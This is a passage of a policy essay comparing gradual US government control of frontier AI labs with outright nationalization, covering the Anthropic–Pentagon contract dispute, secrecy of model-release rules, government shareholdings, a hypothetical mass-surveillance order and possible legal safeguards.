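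*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) finds the same problem in military AI. Rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons increasingly come from agreements that bind only the government and one supplier. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a kind of deal exempt from the main procurement rules and from the usual law on contract disputes. The two sides can write their own dispute procedure or have none. Even under an ordinary contract, a supplier generally has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later.

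Officials can also reward companies that cooperate. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* observes that the June 2026 executive order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive new models early and no limit on how long their early access can last. One law firm quickly advised companies to position themselves for selection. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that want access therefore have a good reason not to criticize the officials who grant it.

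The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed extending the any-lawful-use term to its contracts. Its draft would forbid AI systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's policies. A lab that kept such policies could then lose civilian as well as military work.

### What the public cannot see

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency, but not from a private company. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court applied this limit even to data from government-funded research, because the private researchers had kept the data. If an agency obtains a company's records, it can usually withhold confidential business information. The Pentagon can also withhold for five years the proposals and confidential technical material that companies submit for "other transactions".

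So nobody can use the Act to demand a lab's safety tests, usage logs or internal emails about a government request. A private company can also delete most of its records, while a government AGI project would have to preserve them, and historians might read them decades later even if they were secret at first.

Private ownership also makes some information public, through lawsuits and disclosure rules that a secret government project would not face. The public can read Dario Amodei's emails with the Pentagon because a company sued, and a Commerce Department lawyer's warnings to Intel because a shareholder sued. Publicly traded companies also have to describe their major risks to investors.

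The government's rules for reviewing new models were still secret in the autumn of 2026. The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. But it did not publish the text, the names of the participating companies or the legal basis, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices for the documents on 1 September, and its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked for a preliminary injunction. In mid-October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters a great deal to America's allies.

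The NSA's tests of AI models' hacking ability are classified, so a second opinion would naturally come from a civilian agency. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the tests are secret and the testers answer to the president's staff, outsiders cannot tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed them.

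### A regulator that owns shares

A government that buys part of an AI company may become its shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. PYMNTS identifies this combination as a serious risk. If the government owned 5% of Anthropic at its target valuation, and blocking a model cut the share price by 10%, the government would lose $7 billion on paper. The safety testers would lose no money themselves, but they might work for a president who likes to talk about the government's gains.

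A conflict of interest can do damage even if officials behave well. In February 2010, when the US government owned most of General Motors, the transportation secretary told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them, then withdrew the remark the same day. Toyota's safety problems were real, but critics asked whether the government was helping its own car company. A Cato Institute (2026) commentary argues more generally that when a president has this much discretion over individual companies, "every decision becomes suspect".

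The government can also profit from a regulatory decision without owning shares. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Lawfare argues that Congress never meant national security laws to let officials sell approvals, and that Congress should ban such payments.

Congress has struggled to investigate the government's shareholdings. According to a separate Cato Institute (2026) article, the administration stonewalled Democrats who demanded records. House Republicans also blocked a subpoena for Donald Trump Jr. about the deal with Vulcan Elements, in which the president's family had a financial interest. A minority party usually cannot force anyone to answer its questions. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027, so this check may soon become stronger without any change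 in the law.

### Can the steps be reversed?

Defenders of gradual control have a good reply to all this. Several companies remain, each can sue, refuse or speak out, and the government can undo any step that turns out badly. Some steps have in fact been short-lived:

- President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting requirements after about 15 months.
- A court suspended the government-wide ban on Anthropic after four weeks. The General Services Administration restored the company's products on 3 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.
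- The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days.

Other steps have lasted. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 procurement law was still in force after nine months, and the government has kept its Intel shares. Ten years after the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Davidoff Solomon and Zaring described the government's investment in the two companies as impossible to exit.

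An order may have lasting effects even if the government quickly reverses it. By the time Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic had promised officials more access to its future models and OpenAI had agreed to delay GPT-5.6, so the government kept much of the influence it had gained through the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that a president can undo executive measures as easily as make them. That applies to safeguards as well as restrictions, so the possibility of reversal is only partly reassuring.

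### Does one refusal change anything?

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms did not stop the military from using AI. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), American forces reportedly used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran that weekend. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep using the model until the government had a replacement.

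Anthropic's refusal changed OpenAI's terms. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott by OpenAI's users helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. By 2 March, three days after announcing its deal, OpenAI had added a clause against domestic surveillance. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. A government project would not face this kind of customer pressure, because it would have no customers who could leave for a rival.

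Other companies spoke up too, though often through trade associations, which is safer than criticizing a large customer alone. In April, four associations filed a joint brief in Anthropic's appeal, and TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) warned that the designation endangered federal procurement.

A lab's refusal prevents a use of AI only if every other capable lab also refuses. Suppose four labs could do the work and each has a 70% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Adding labs makes it more likely that at least one will object publicly, but also that at least one will agree. The decisions are not independent, however, because punishing the first lab to refuse makes the others less willing to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI,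 would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

### An order to watch everyone

Suppose a president orders an intelligence agency to profile every adult in the country. The agency already holds government records and buys location and browsing data from commercial brokers. It needs a frontier model to link these data and flag people who might organize protests. Government lawyers write a secret opinion that the order is legal.

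In a single government project, the order goes to the director, who gives it to a small team. If AI agents do most of the work, only a few people need to know about it. The director or the team could refuse, but the president could replace them.

Whether a private lab can see the surveillance and stop it depends largely on where its model runs. If the model runs on the agency's own classified network, as Claude did at the Pentagon, the lab can do neither. If it runs in a company's cloud, the lab may be able to do both. OpenAI says that its military models run only in the cloud, and that its software and security-cleared staff can check how the Pentagon uses them. OpenAI might notice the profiling within days and block it.

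The company's contract would help less. The clause forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, but Tillipman points out that officials might describe information about Americans as a by-product of some other task. The government would interpret the clause first, and the company might wait months or years for a ruling.

Earlier surveillance programmes give some idea of how long court challenges and public disclosure would take. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked the phone company Qwest for its customers' call records. Qwest refused, but other companies took part, and the public did not learn of the refusal until 2006. In 2007, Yahoo went to a secret court to fight a demand for users' communications without individual warrants. The government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day, and the company lost its appeal after about nine months. Almost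 five more years passed before the public learned which company had resisted.

Citizens have waited longer. In *Jewel v. NSA*, AT&T customers challenged mass surveillance in 2008, and the case ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the programme was legal. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee, leaked a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over customer records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could use the order to show that the government had collected its records. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal in May 2015, 23 months after the leak. The government needed the order because a private company held the data.

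The times in the table are rough estimates based on these cases and on Anthropic's.

| | Single government project | Private labs under gradual control |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the order | The director, a small team, government lawyers and perhaps a few members of Congress | Agency staff, lawyers and perhaps a few members of Congress; also the company, within days, if it can monitor the model |
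| Who can refuse | The director and the team | Agency staff; also the company, before it signs or by blocking the use |
| How long a refusal delays the work | Days or weeks, until the president replaces them | Hours or weeks if another lab is ready; months if none is |
| Who can sue | Citizens who can prove that the project profiled them | The same citizens, and the company |
| Time to a ruling | About two years after a leak; possibly never without one | Weeks for a company in open court, or nine months in secret; the same as under a project for citizens |
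| When the public learns | After a leak, probably years later | Within days if a company objects publicly; otherwise years later |

Gradual state control protects citizens better than outright nationalization if the company knows what the government is doing and is willing to object. The two paths are almost the same if the model runs on a government network under a contract that allows any lawful use, because the company, though still private, cannot refuse uses it doesn't know about.

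### Does gradual control lead to a takeover?

Cheng and Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* that gradual control makes a takeover less necessary. A government that can already test models early, delay their release and use them for any lawful purpose gains little from buying the company. Similarly, according to the Cairo Review, hard nationalization will probably become a serious option only if the milder stages fail or a crisis occurs.

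But the same steps make a takeover easier to carry out. Officials who have spent years inside a lab know where it keeps its weights and which employees matter. Some of those employees already hold clearances, and the best models may already run at secure sites. A new regulator could also gain emergency powers and use them sooner than expected. On 30 July 2008, Congress created the agency that took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac 38 days later.

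Gradual control therefore probably lowers the chance of a takeover in ordinary times and raises the chance that one succeeds in an emergency. It may also concentrate power without provoking the opposition that a seizure would. The steel companies could sue at once because President Truman had openly seized their mills, but an AI company that gives up its independence through many small agreements may never have a comparable case. Greg Lukianoff, a free speech advocate quoted by the R Street Institute, fears a government-empowered oligopoly of AI companies for much the same reasons he fears a government monopoly.

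### Safeguards for both paths

Published rules are the simplest safeguard. A government project could publish the uses it forbids, and a government that works through private labs could publish its contracts and its standards for releasing models. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring would require disclosure of deals, a waiting period, a clear legal basis and equal treatment of similar companies. These requirements would have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic could have compared its treatment with that of its competitors. The main weakness of published rules is that officials can classify the most important parts. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring also admit that courts may not enforce their principles unless Congress makes them law.

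Statutory limits would bind every agency and supplier, so they would not depend on one chief executive's conscience. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* supports this approach because it questions whether private companies should decide basic questions of privacy and national security. Lawfare makes a similar point with the example of a future president who might want to drop xAI if it refused to help with asylum cases or civil rights enforcement. People who like Anthropic's limits might object to that refusal.

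A law can fail to check the executive branch because that branch interprets it first, often in secret. After 2001, Congress let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a secret court accepted the government's view that this power covered nearly every American's phone records, and no ordinary appeals court rejected that view until 2015. A limit on AI surveillance would work better if it defined surveillance precisely and required the government to publish its legal interpretations.

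The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, Congress can reverse such a decision only by passing a bill, which the president can veto.

Independent auditors could check what happens on classified networks. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes technical review bodies with security clearances and legal authority to verify that an AI contract's safeguards work in practice. The same auditors could inspect a government project, where they would matter more because no company would be watching. Tillipman (2026) considers the government's failure to secure audit rights and transparency a bigger problem than the dispute over Anthropic's terms. But the auditors would need clearances and budgets from the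 government they were checking. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the US board that reviews surveillance programmes for their effects on privacy, which left it without enough members to do its full job.

Auditors also need information to start from. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants companies to report serious incidents and reveal more about the models they use internally. Such reports help the government watch companies, but they can help restrain the government only if Congress or the public can read them too.

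Protected reporting would let staff tell an inspector general, a congressional committee or a court about an illegal order without losing their jobs. It suits both hard and soft nationalization, and matters most where very few people know about the order. The government can still punish a whistleblower by taking away a security clearance, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have mostly declined to review whether such a decision was justified. A researcher without a clearance could not work at a government project, but could still find an unclassified job at a private lab.

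An AI system that refused illegal orders might stop the profiling even if every human agreed to it, unless someone had trained the refusals away. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that telling AI to follow the law is also a problem because current law places duties on people, so it is unclear what it would mean for an AI agent to break the law. Lawmakers could give AI agents legal duties of their own.

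Where the government owns shares in a company, holding them in a separate fund, as Kalash recommends, would make it harder for officials to use them to give the company orders. But the president would still know that the Treasury gains when the company does well.
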